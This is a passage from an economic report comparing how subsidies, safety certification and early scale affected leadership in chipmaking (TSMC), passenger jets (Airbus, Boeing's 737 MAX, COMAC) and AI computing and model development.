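Governments strongly influenced who led, mostly through subsidies, trade policy and antitrust law. The clearest case of a rule that hurt a leader is the 1986 trade agreement in which Japan, under threat of American tariffs, agreed to limit its chip exports and to aim for American firms to supply 20 percent of its home market by 1992. The agreement was meant to help American chipmakers, and it steadied prices. But Bown and Wang find that the better prices also let firms in other economies enter the market profitably. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6 percent in 1987 to 16 percent in 1999.

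This resembles what opponents of AI regulation fear, since restricting the leader created an opening for rivals that the restriction did not cover. But the restriction directly limited what Japanese firms could sell and supported the price newcomers received. A safety test does neither, unless it is so slow or expensive that it keeps products off the market.

American antitrust policy probably helped foreign rivals as well. AT&T and IBM were among the biggest chipmakers of their day but kept most of their output in-house, partly because they worried that antitrust authorities would question their terms of sale to competitors. Their Japanese counterparts sold freely in the United States. Goldberg and colleagues write that antitrust policy also helped make American technology available abroad.

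Safety and environmental rules play only a small part in this history. Goldberg and colleagues mention weaker environmental standards abroad, along with lower wages, as an advantage of outsourcing production. Such rules may have influenced where factories went, but the study does not measure their effect. Intel's decline came from poor yields, not from these rules.

### What holds TSMC's position today

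Bown and Wang estimate that a leading-edge plant now costs about $20 billion. That is about seventy times the total TSMC had raised by the end of 1988, before adjusting for inflation.

Chiang explains in his oral history why a newcomer can't start small. A modern line needs about 300 machines, some of which process 300 wafers an hour and others only three. A plant with one of each can finish only three wafers an hour, and its fastest machines stand idle nearly all the time. Buying a second slow machine doubles output at little extra cost. The cost per wafer falls steeply until a plant makes 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month, and Chiang thinks it needs at least 30,000 to compete. Big customers also pay 15 to 20 percent less for the same equipment.

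Research costs also favor large companies. Chiang estimated that developing a leading-edge process required a budget of about $2 billion or more, and that a company needed revenue of about $40 billion to afford it. At the time, only TSMC, Intel and Samsung were that large. TSMC's sales passed $40 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

TSMC can fill such plants because it pools orders from many designers, who have good reasons to stay. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* explains that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, while the chip is a small part of the finished system's cost. A designer who switched to save a few dollars would risk a late or faulty product. The risk of switching is a problem even for Intel, whose technology Stratechery considers close to TSMC's.

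TSMC's relations with equipment suppliers are less certain to protect its lead. It works closely with companies such as ASML, which makes lithography machines, to solve production problems quickly. But ASML also sells to TSMC's rivals, and Goldberg and colleagues suspect that some of what ASML learns in Taiwan reaches those rivals through the machines they buy.

Capital spending protects TSMC too, though the company does not seem to build spare plants to deter rivals. It spent $41 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, but its spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as demand for AI chips took off. A new plant takes two to three years to build, so customers now face a shortage. Stratechery argues that this caution is rational, because a foundry's costs hardly fall when demand does. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that careless expansion would be "a big disaster".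 Stratechery also argues that the largest buyers are losing sales because of the shortage, which gives them a reason to pay for a second supplier.

Samsung has not yet benefited much. Its share of contract chipmaking fell from 12.4 percent in early 2023 to 5.9 percent in mid-2026, according to UDN's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026). SMIC more than doubled its quarterly revenue over the same period, but its share remained at 5 to 6 percent because the market grew so fast.

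### What wafer prices reveal about learning

Yields also improve with experience, and Goldberg and colleagues have tried to measure the benefit. The February 2026 revision of their study uses 17,089 responses from a quarterly survey of what chip designers paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers made for designers without factories and excludes memory chips. It records each manufacturer's country but not its name, so the study models each country as a single firm. This is a fair approximation for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates.

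The survey records prices rather than costs, so the study infers costs in much the same way as Irwin and Klenow did. In the model, costs depend on wages, the quality of the wafers and experience, which the study estimates approximately as:

experience = own output of this technology + 0.18 × own output of other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output of this technology

The learning rate is 22.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.4 to 27.9 percent. The second term represents economies of scope, and the third represents spillovers across borders. A manufacturer learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from a foreign one, but foreign output is often more than seven times as large.

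Suppose the world has made seven million wafers with some technology. The leader made four million of them, as well as ten million with older technologies. Spillovers give a complete newcomer about one million wafers' worth of experience. The leader has about 6.2 million, so the newcomer's costs are nearly twice the leader's. If experience with older technologies did not count, the newcomer's costs would be about 74 percent higher than the leader's.

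Economies of scope matter even more when a new technology arrives. In the example, the leader would begin with 2.5 million wafers' worth of experience and the newcomer with none. For memory chips, Irwin and Klenow found that experience seldom carried over to the next generation, which may be one reason leadership there changed hands more easily.

The high learning rate depends on how one interprets latecomers' prices. The estimate would be 4.5 percent if manufacturers could learn only from their own output of the same technology. Allowing for economies of scope raises it to 12.4 percent, and adding foreign spillovers brings it to 22.3 percent. Taiwan and Japan introduced 90 nm wafers at high prices that soon fell, whereas China entered later at a low price that declined slowly. Goldberg and colleagues infer that China had already absorbed much of what the leaders had learned. Subsidies for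 early production could create the same pattern, and the study cannot rule them out for China. But latecomers in other countries also started with low prices, so learning is the more plausible general explanation.

TSMC appears to set prices with future learning in mind, as Chang did at Texas Instruments. In the model, Taiwanese wafers would cost about 9 percent more if manufacturers ignored the effect of current output on future costs, the largest difference for any country in the study.

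### Chinese subsidies in proportion

Goldberg and colleagues also test the belief that China's subsidies to its chipmakers are exceptionally large. They identified 58 policies in 17 countries from 2010 to 2022 and estimated what each was worth. China spent by far the most in dollars, but South Korea spent more relative to the size of its economy, at $51 for every $1,000 of average annual GDP against China's $42.

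In their second method, they adjust the cost estimates for wages, quality and other measured factors, then treat any remaining cost advantage over Taiwan as a production subsidy. That remaining advantage was 6.8 percent for Japan, 6.6 percent for South Korea, 6.3 percent for China and 4.3 percent for the United States. China is not an outlier by either method.

Both methods are rough. The spending total for China includes provincial figures from a market research firm whose methods are unknown, and it counts the full value of loans and investments rather than only the subsidy in them. The cost method leaves out research subsidies and could misclassify some other advantage as state aid.

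China spent heavily on chipmaking, but according to figures the study cites, it had 7 percent of chip fabrication in the early 2020s, none of it at the frontier. Its access to foreign technology was poor, and American export controls have since restricted it further. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. A rival with money and few restrictions may therefore be unable to take advantage of a leader's delay.

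### Arizona as a test of whether the skill can move

TSMC's American expansion tests whether its ability depends on being in Taiwan. The company is investing $265 billion in chip factories in Arizona, including $100 billion added in July 2026, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026). It already makes some chips there. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) reports that TSMC has finished building its second Arizona plant and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned.

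TSMC expects its overseas plants to take nearly two percentage points off its gross margin in 2026 and three to four points in later years, which it can easily afford. With a margin of about 66 percent, a loss of two points means that production costs across the company are about 6 percent higher than they would otherwise be. Since most production is still in Taiwan, the percentage increase for an overseas wafer must be a good deal larger. The margin estimate includes Japan and does not separate the effects of wages, construction and yields.

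The move is also incomplete. Stratechery noted in early 2026 that chips made in Arizona still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing, and TSMC is expanding its newest process, 2 nm, in the Taiwanese cities of Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

TSMC's experience in Arizona so far suggests that it can take much of its skill abroad if it accepts higher costs. It is weak evidence of whether another company could acquire that skill. In talks with Terafab, a chip project of Elon Musk's companies, about a possible plant in Texas, Wei has insisted that TSMC run any factory itself.

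## Airbus, state support and safety certification in aircraft

Large passenger jets are a nearly ideal case for the view that early scale protects a leader. A manufacturer spends billions on a design before delivering any planes, then sells the first ones at a loss while its workers learn to build them. Designs also last far longer than generations of chips. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, put the life of a successful airframe at about twenty years, so a company whose design fails may not survive to try another. They concluded that the world market could support at most two makers of closely competing planes, and perhaps only one without government help.

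In the early 1970s, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed each launched a three-engine wide-body (a jet with two aisles), the DC-10 and the L-1011, for a market too small for both. Both companies lost heavily. Lockheed stopped making civil aircraft, and McDonnell Douglas merged into Boeing in 1997. Boeing was left in the lead but later lost it to Airbus, which had delivered its first plane 16 years after Boeing delivered its first jetliner. European governments paid for Airbus's entry, and a safety failure at Boeing later widened Airbus's lead.

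### A subsidy that decides who stays in

When a market has room for only one profitable firm, a fairly small subsidy can determine which firm that is. James Brander and Barbara Spencer worked out the theory in the early 1980s. Krugman (1987) explains it in *Is Free Trade Passé?* with an imaginary contest between Boeing and Airbus to build a 150-seat jet. Each firm either produces the plane or stays out, and both would sell only to other countries. The numbers are profits above the normal return on capital.

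| Boeing | Airbus | Boeing's profit | Airbus's profit, no subsidy | Airbus's profit, subsidy of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces | Produces | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Produces | Stays out | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays out | Produces | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| Stays out | Stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Krugman assumes that Boeing has a head start and can commit itself first. Without a subsidy, Airbus would then lose 5 by producing and nothing by staying out, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100.

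Now suppose that, before Boeing commits, European governments promise Airbus 10 if it produces, whatever Boeing does. Airbus will earn 5 if Boeing produces and 110 if it doesn't. Both are more than the zero it would earn by staying out, so Airbus is certain to produce. Boeing can work this out, and since it would lose 5 by producing alongside Airbus, it stays out. Airbus earns 110, of which 10 is taxpayers' money and 100 is profit that would have gone to America.

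The subsidy's effect depends on its timing. If Boeing has already committed to producing when the subsidy arrives, both firms produce. Airbus then makes a profit of 5, but the subsidy costs taxpayers 10, so Europe is 5 worse off than if it had done nothing.

Krugman did not recommend the policy. A government never knows the numbers in the table, and a small error reverses the result. If Boeing would earn 5 rather than lose 5 with both firms in the market, it would stay, and Europe would again pay 10 for a profit of 5. Economists also cannot be sure a subsidy is the right tool. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that when two firms compete on price rather than quantity, the best policy can be an export tax.

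The other government may also retaliate. If Washington paid Boeing 10 as well, both firms would produce and earn 5 each, both treasuries would pay 10, and each country would be 5 worse off. Even a subsidy that works harms other industries, because the favoured firm bids engineers and capital away from them. If the market has room for four or five firms instead of one, competition passes most of the benefit on to foreign customers. Krugman also expected companies to capture such programmes. Boeing had political influence. Oatley (2019), in *A State-Centered Approach to Trade Politics*, recalls President George W. Bush promising its workers in 2004 that he would end European subsidies to Airbus.

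Krugman's table can be adapted to safety rules, though he doesn't discuss them. If a rule costs Boeing 10 and Airbus nothing, Boeing still earns 90 by committing first, and Airbus still stays out. If the rule costs both firms 10, Airbus has even less reason to enter, since it would now lose 15. But a rule that held Boeing back until Airbus had committed would give Airbus the whole 100, however little the rule cost. In a market this small, then, an expensive rule hurts the leader much less than one that takes away its head start.

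### How Airbus caught up

In 1970 Boeing had 60 percent of the world market for commercial aircraft and Douglas had 26 percent, according to American Compass' *Airbus’s Industrial Flight Plan* (2023), a case study from a think tank that favours industrial policy. The French, British and German governments had been considering a joint wide-body since 1965, and in 1967 they agreed to bear the entire cost of developing it, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. The British government withdrew in 1969, so the French and German partners set up Airbus Industrie as a consortium in December 1970. Britain rejoined in 1979.

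Their plane, the A300, filled a gap in the market because it was smaller than the American wide-bodies and cheaper to run on medium-length routes. Even so, Airbus delivered only 57 between 1974 and 1978, while American manufacturers delivered more than 1,200 large jets. Sales picked up in 1979 and fell again after Boeing's rival 767 arrived in 1982. Baldwin and Krugman doubt that a private company would have survived the slow start. Airbus entered the larger market for single-aisle jets in 1988 with the A320, about twenty years after Boeing's 737.

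European governments supported Airbus mainly with loans to develop particular planes, known as launch aid. Airbus had to repay the money only if the business did well enough, so launch aid worked more like a shareholder's stake than ordinary debt, and taxpayers took the loss if a plane failed. Because airlines pay for planes in dollars, Germany also protected its part of the consortium against a weak dollar. The economist Gernot Klepper expected this guarantee to cost about 240 million marks in 1990 alone.

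There is no agreed total for the state support Airbus received. Boeing sometimes suggested a subsidy of $10–12 billion for the A300, several times what Baldwin and Krugman calculated. American trade officials later put subsidised financing for all of Airbus's planes at about $18 billion. European officials replied that they expected their loans to be repaid and that Boeing had its own support through military contracts. State money does not fully explain Airbus's success, since earlier European airliners also had it and failed. Works in Progress attributes that success mainly to Airbus's attention to what airlines wanted.

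The United States and the European Community agreed in 1992 to limit direct support to 33 percent of a plane's development cost. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2004 and challenged Airbus's launch aid at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the European Union challenged American support for Boeing. The WTO found fault with both. It allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year in 2019, and the EU to put tariffs on $4 billion of American goods in 2020. The tariffs hit producers outside the aircraft industry, including winemakers and tractor manufacturers, much as Krugman had feared. In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years, and Airbus had stayed in the market throughout the dispute.

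Airbus first delivered more planes than Boeing in 2003. Boeing retook the lead in 2012 but has trailed every year since 2019. The most recent totals come from dpa-AFX's *Airbus muss bis Jahresende noch rund 250 Jets ausliefern* (2026) and Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Les livraisons d’avions commerciaux de Boeing en baisse conséquente en octobre* (2026).

| Deliveries | Airbus | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
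| 2003 | 305 | 281 |
| 2018 | 800 | 806 |
| 2019 | 863 | 380 |
| 2020 | 566 | 157 |
| 2024 | 766 | 348 |
| 2025 | 793 | 600 |
| January–October 2026 | 621 | 524 |

Airbus delivered 82 jets in November and Boeing delivered 43, according to provisional figures in Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026). Airbus aims to deliver a record 870 in 2026.

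Boeing's early scale therefore protected it from private competitors but not from Airbus, a patient rival with public money. Even so, Airbus took 29 years from its first delivery to overtake Boeing. Someone who fears for the American lead in AI could be reassured that this took so long or alarmed that it happened.

### Who gained from the A300

Krugman's table leaves out the airlines and their passengers, who turned out to matter most when he and Richard Baldwin tried to measure the A300's effects. They built a model of competition between the A300 and the 767. In it, each firm spends $1.5 billion on development, and production costs fall by about 13 percent each time output doubles. They adjusted the model until it matched 1984 prices and market shares, then ran it again without Airbus.

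Without Airbus, the model has Boeing charging $69 million for a 767 in 1984 instead of $50 million. In 1974 dollars, and with future sums discounted at 5 percent a year, the gains and losses from Airbus's entry come to:

| | Gain to buyers | Loss to Boeing or taxpayers | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | $1.43 billion | $1.47 billion (taxpayers) | About even |
| United States | $2.30 billion | $5.28 billion (Boeing) | −$2.98 billion |
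| Rest of the world | $1.81 billion | None | +$1.81 billion |

On these figures, Boeing lost far more than Europe gained. Baldwin and Krugman call the A300 "a beggar-thy-neighbor and beggar-thyself policy". Unlike in the payoff table, Boeing entered despite the subsidy and Airbus lost money.

The result for Europe depends on how sensitive airlines are to price. If they are less sensitive than the main case assumes, the subsidy shrinks to $0.3 billion, European buyers gain almost $2 billion, and the project looks worthwhile. If they are more sensitive, Europe loses about $1 billion. The United States loses in all these versions. Two economists who commented on the study raised more fundamental problems. Richard Harris objected that it treats Boeing as unsubsidised, despite its close ties to the American military. Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have entered the market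 if Airbus hadn't, giving buyers a second supplier without any European subsidy. She also noted that firms learn across generations of aircraft, so an unprofitable first plane may lead to profits later.

Damien Neven and Paul Seabright's longer-term simulation of Airbus's whole range, published in 1995, produced better results for European taxpayers. They estimated that governments would probably earn a comfortable return on their investment, again mostly from profits that Boeing would otherwise have made. Buyers gained only modestly, because splitting production between more firms raised costs and because Airbus weakened McDonnell Douglas, which had also been keeping prices down. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether Europe gained, but both found that Boeing lost the most.

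Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, compared actual aircraft prices before and after the 1992 agreement limiting subsidies, instead of simulating the whole contest. They allowed for economic growth, the price of oil and changes in competition. Prices rose by about 3.7 percent, as would be expected if the agreement had raised the cost of making each plane by about 5 percent. Airbus's prices rose no more than Boeing's. The agreement therefore hurt airlines but saved taxpayers some of the subsidy. Other changes that began in 1992 could also have affected prices, and Irwin and Pavcnik acknowledge that they can never truly isolate the agreement's effect.

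They also forecast that the Airbus A380, a double-decker meant to break the Boeing 747's hold on the largest jets, would reduce the 747's share of the long-range wide-body market by up to 14.8 percentage points, and the share of Airbus's existing wide-bodies by even more. Airbus ended A380 production in 2021 after building 251 planes. A company with money and state backing can still choose the wrong product, and its new product can take customers from its existing ones.

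### Lockheed and the L-1011

Lockheed entered the wide-body market early and spent heavily, but still failed. Benkard (2004), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft*, reconstructed its costs from annual reports and found that the L-1011 sold for less than the cost of its labour and materials for almost all of its 14 years in production. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on production, or roughly $10 million for each of the about 250 planes built, on top of $2.5 billion for development. Its shareholders bore the production losses, while airlines benefited from the low prices.

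Benkard argues that it was rational for Lockheed to sell below cost for so long. Each sale moved the company down its learning curve, and it always had a reasonable chance of better sales later. In a model of the industry with these features, a rational firm prices much as Lockheed did and delays leaving the market.

Lockheed's sales did not improve, and the company lost much of what it had learned. Deliveries fell from 41 in 1974 to eight in 1978. Benkard's 2000 study of forgetting used Lockheed's labour records and found that the company was losing about 4 percent of its accumulated experience each month, which would leave only about 60 percent after a year. Planes began to take more hours to build as output fell, so early scale is worth little in this industry unless orders continue.

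Benkard also used the model to test a rule that would stop any firm from exceeding a set market share. The cap would very probably hurt airlines and passengers, because a firm that builds fewer aircraft has less chance to learn. In the model, competition without the cap already produced about 90 percent of the benefit that an ideal planner could achieve. A dominant aircraft maker may therefore benefit customers even when it harms rivals, and a regulator who weakens it to promote competition could raise prices.

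### A safety rule that binds every seller

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, an airliner needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registers it, wherever its manufacturer is based. Before that, a regulator has to approve the design and issue a type certificate. The manufacturer's home regulator does most of this work, checking analyses, ground tests and flight tests against a published standard. Regulators elsewhere then decide how much of that work to accept and how much to repeat.

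The two most commercially important regulators are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Airbus needs the FAA's approval to sell to American airlines, and Boeing needs EASA's to sell to European ones. Neither company can gain much in the other's home market by persuading its own government to be lenient. Opponents of AI regulation describe a quite different situation, in which a country's rules burden its own companies but not their foreign rivals.

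Certification is a common rule that limits every competitor at once, and several proposals for regulating AI borrow from it. But somebody still has to enforce common rules, and a newcomer can find them harder to satisfy than a firm that has been through the process many times.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's worst setback began when it tried to keep up with Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new single-aisle plane, but in 2011 it chose the quicker and cheaper option of putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

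The new engines were bigger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s without simulator training, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

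American law lets the FAA delegate much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, because the manufacturer has far more engineers who know the plane. But those employees depend on the company whose work they are checking. During flight testing Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, and important FAA officials did not find out. A 2020 report by the Democratic majority of the House transport committee blamed the pressure to compete with the A320neo, mistaken assumptions about how fast pilots would react, Boeing's concealment of information and the FAA's weak oversight of delegated work.

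In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crew could not stop it from forcing the plane down. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Within days of the second crash, regulators around the world had grounded the model, and the FAA did not let it carry passengers again until November 2020.

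The direct cost to Boeing was about $20 billion, mostly for compensating airlines and running a factory that couldn't deliver its planes. Its deliveries fell by more than half in 2019, before the pandemic. In January 2021 Boeing also agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including compensation for airlines, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. In January 2024 a panel came off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA capped production at 38 a month until October 2025.

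Boeing is still recovering. Head Topics' *Boeing livre 524 avions commerciaux sur les dix premiers mois de 2026* (2026) reports that the company is building 47 of its 737s a month and that a shortage of wings now prevents it from building them faster. Boeing's new wide-body, the 777X, should enter service in 2027, seven years late (Reuters' *Boeing deliveries fall 17% in November, trail Airbus* (2025)).

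Airbus's share of deliveries rose mainly because Boeing's output fell. Airbus delivered 793 planes in 2025, slightly fewer than the 800 in 2018, because the pandemic and then shortages, especially of engines, held it back. Airbus gained more clearly in orders. CAPA's *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries, 1174 gross orders for 9M2026* (2026) gives Airbus a backlog of 9,310 planes at the end of September, against 6,979 for Boeing a month later. At 870 planes a year, Airbus's backlog is almost eleven years of work. An airline unhappy with Boeing would have to join a very long queue, which has probably done more than loyalty to keep Boeing in business.

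The episode is strong evidence that a leader can lose more by cutting corners on safety than it could plausibly have saved. A second sensor and honest training requirements would have cost Boeing far less than $20 billion, even if they had led to some lost sales to Airbus. The episode also supports the claim that racing makes competitors careless, because Boeing took the shortcuts while rushing to compete with the A320neo.

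The MAX is only one case, and people remember it because it went so badly, while shortcuts that saved a manufacturer money and did no harm go uncounted. The causes of air crashes are also unusually easy to trace, since investigators recover flight recorders and publish what they find, and regulators can then ground a whole fleet. A company whose carelessness caused slower or less visible damage might keep what it had gained. The crashes also don't show how strict certification should be, because the FAA's standards applied to the MAX all along and the failure was in checking that the plane met them.

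### COMAC and the wait for foreign approval

The same system of approvals can keep newcomers out. The Congressional Research Service (2011) asked whether Boeing and Airbus could stay ahead of new makers of single-aisle jets, and whether China would keep its market open. China's entrant is the C919, which state-owned COMAC built to compete with the A320 and the 737. COMAC started the programme in 2008 and first flew the plane in 2017. China's regulator certified it in September 2022, and China Eastern began carrying passengers on it in May 2023.

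EASA has been examining the C919 for years. In April 2025 its executive director, Florian Guillermet, said approval would take another three to six years. Until then European airlines can't fly it, and many airlines elsewhere prefer a plane with European or American approval because it is easier to finance and resell. A delay like this is expensive for a company that has already spent its development money, and it gives Airbus and Boeing more time to improve their own planes.

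A lack of money isn't holding COMAC back. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2020 that the company had received $49–72 billion in state-related support, far more than any estimate of the subsidy to the A300. In Krugman's table, a promised subsidy of 10 was enough to bring Airbus into the market and drive Boeing out, but the table doesn't include the possibility that a producer builds its plane and then waits years for permission to sell it.

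Certification is only one of COMAC's problems, and it may not be the main one. Even if EASA approved the C919 tomorrow, few European airlines could get one soon. COMAC delivered fewer than 20 in each of 2024 and 2025, too few to meet demand in China, where it already had permission to sell. The plane's engines come from an American-French company, and in 2025 the American government suspended export licences for them for several weeks. Airlines also want spare parts and trained mechanics wherever they fly, which takes years to arrange.

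Protectionism is also hard to distinguish from caution. EASA is assessing the first large jet from a manufacturer with no record in Europe, and after the MAX it has good reason not to rely on another regulator's assessment. An agency that wanted to shield Airbus would ask for much the same documents. China has used the same regulatory power. It was the first country to ground the 737 MAX, and its airlines did not resume commercial flights with the plane until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA cleared it.

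## Whether spending on computing gives AI companies a lasting lead

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) expect to spend $720–740 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That is about twelve times TSMC's budget for the year. If heavy early spending secures a lasting lead in any industry, it should in AI.

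But the spending supports two businesses, owning data centres and developing models. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out their data centres through cloud platforms, while Meta keeps its own mainly for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate on models and rent much of their computing. Alphabet is in both businesses. A data-centre owner holds equipment that rivals must pay for and wait to receive, whereas a model developer's lead consists mostly of knowledge, which is harder to keep from rivals.

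### What the owners of data centres have

| Company | 2026 spending expected in January | 2026 spending expected in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Few companies can afford to compete at this level, and the spending is straining even these four companies' finances. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Fitzgerald nevertheless thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

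Still, the expense has not kept everyone out. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 money going to its data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Cost alone keeps out only companies that can't raise the money, and investors have so far been willing to fund several very large bets on AI.

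Scarcity probably protects the owners of computing capacity more than cost does at the moment. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew by 48 percent in a year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeded supply. Alphabet has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity and energy in future years. Agreements like these reserve supply before rivals can get it. Lieberman found that securing scarce inputs early seldom brings a large advantage, but AI may be an exception while TSMC cannot make enough chips.

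Customers may also find it hard to leave a cloud platform that holds their data and software. Amazon's management reports that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its ordinary storage and computing, which would make switching suppliers more disruptive.

Data centres are easier to repurpose than chip factories or aircraft designs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an October interview that if his company's own plans fell short, "plenty of other people want all our compute" (discussed in Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). This flexibility reduces the owner's risk, but it also lowers the barrier to developing AI models, because a newcomer with a good idea can rent computing instead of building it.

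Feeley points out that a company that rents chips keeps paying for their loss of value, the owner's profit and the electricity, whereas an owner that has finished paying for a chip pays little beyond running costs. The owner may also develop its own models, as Alphabet does, and could then favour them over its customers' models. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, treat this kind of vertical integration as one of the two main threats to competition in AI. The other is tipping, in which a market shifts to a single supplier.

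### How long the chips protect their owner

AI chips rarely wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google's cloud service shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and that a large academic cluster had to replace fewer than 1 percent of its chips a year. AI chips lose value because newer ones do the same work for less, which lowers the rent an older chip can earn.

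Nvidia's H100 chip, which sold in great numbers from 2023, rented for more than $8 an hour that summer and $3.60 in early 2025. Zeoli calculates the earnings of one bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it makes $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At this year's rents, it would make about $12,000 in each of the next three. Half of the six-year total comes in the first two years, so buying early brings a large but short-lived advantage.

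A shortage of computing power lengthens the advantage, and a glut would shorten it. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and Zuckerberg said in the same interview that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier.

Investors also disagree about how long AI hardware stays useful, because the answer affects the costs companies report. Alphabet spreads the cost of a server over about six years in its accounts, and Meta over five and a half. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks such periods are too long and estimates that the largest companies will understate their costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal,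 2026) objects that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs, because a rival with newer chips can undercut its owner. How long a company's lead lasts therefore depends more on how its chips compare with its rivals' than on whether they still work.

Growth in the world's supply of AI computing erodes the advantage of an early purchase even faster. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that this supply has increased a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. A company that owned all of it then and had bought nothing since would own 0.1 percent today, so a company that leads in computing has to keep buying more to stay ahead.

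Buildings and their power supply may be a more lasting asset than chips. They made up about 35 percent of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter, and Alphabet depreciates them over seven to 40 years. Microsoft has just extended the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, as ServerNews reports in *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. A company that already has a powered site can install new chips there while a latecomer is still looking for land.

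### Is capital the only moat for model developers?

The technology analyst Benedict Evans argued in May 2025 that access to capital was model developers' only moat, meaning an advantage that rivals cannot quickly copy or buy. Evans saw no network effects and nothing else that would let one company take the whole market, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*. On this view, anyone with enough money can build a rival model, so models become commodities and companies compete on the products they build around them.

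Heavy spending has not reliably given companies a lead. According to Second Thoughts, only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars that a leading model required by mid-2026, and three of them had little to show for it. It cites Meta, which had plenty of capital and computing but suffered from repeated changes of leadership. Something besides money must therefore separate the leaders from the rest, most likely skilled researchers and their unpublished knowledge.

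That knowledge has not kept one company in front for long. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers without a fixed test. It uses the rating system of competitive chess, where a difference of Δ points gives the higher-rated model this chance of winning a comparison:

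P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model scored 1340, Google DeepMind's 1303, xAI's 1290 and Anthropic's 1286. At these scores, people would prefer OpenAI's model to Google's about 55 percent of the time and to Anthropic's about 58 percent of the time. The original GPT-4 scored 1186, so OpenAI had gained 154 points in roughly 18 months. At that pace, gaining the 54 points between fourth and first place would take about six months.

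When products are this similar, sellers have to compete on price. Suppose serving a customer costs $60 a year, as in the example at the start of the report, and two developers have equally good models. Each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls until it nears $60 and neither recovers what it spent on development. Korinek and Vipra thought the market in 2024 came close to this, because observers noted that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

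Recent accounts suggest that customers now pay considerably more than that. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of only $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). If its prices had only covered the cost of serving customers, the loss would have been as large as its whole research and training budget. The filing Fortune describes also lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic is relying on years of further growth.

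Anthropic's growth also weakens the idea that being first secures customers. OpenAI had a large lead in users in 2024, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its early start. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) links to a report that describes OpenAI's revenue as stagnant. Some of Anthropic's new business may not have come from OpenAI, since many buyers in this fast-growing market are choosing a supplier for the first time.

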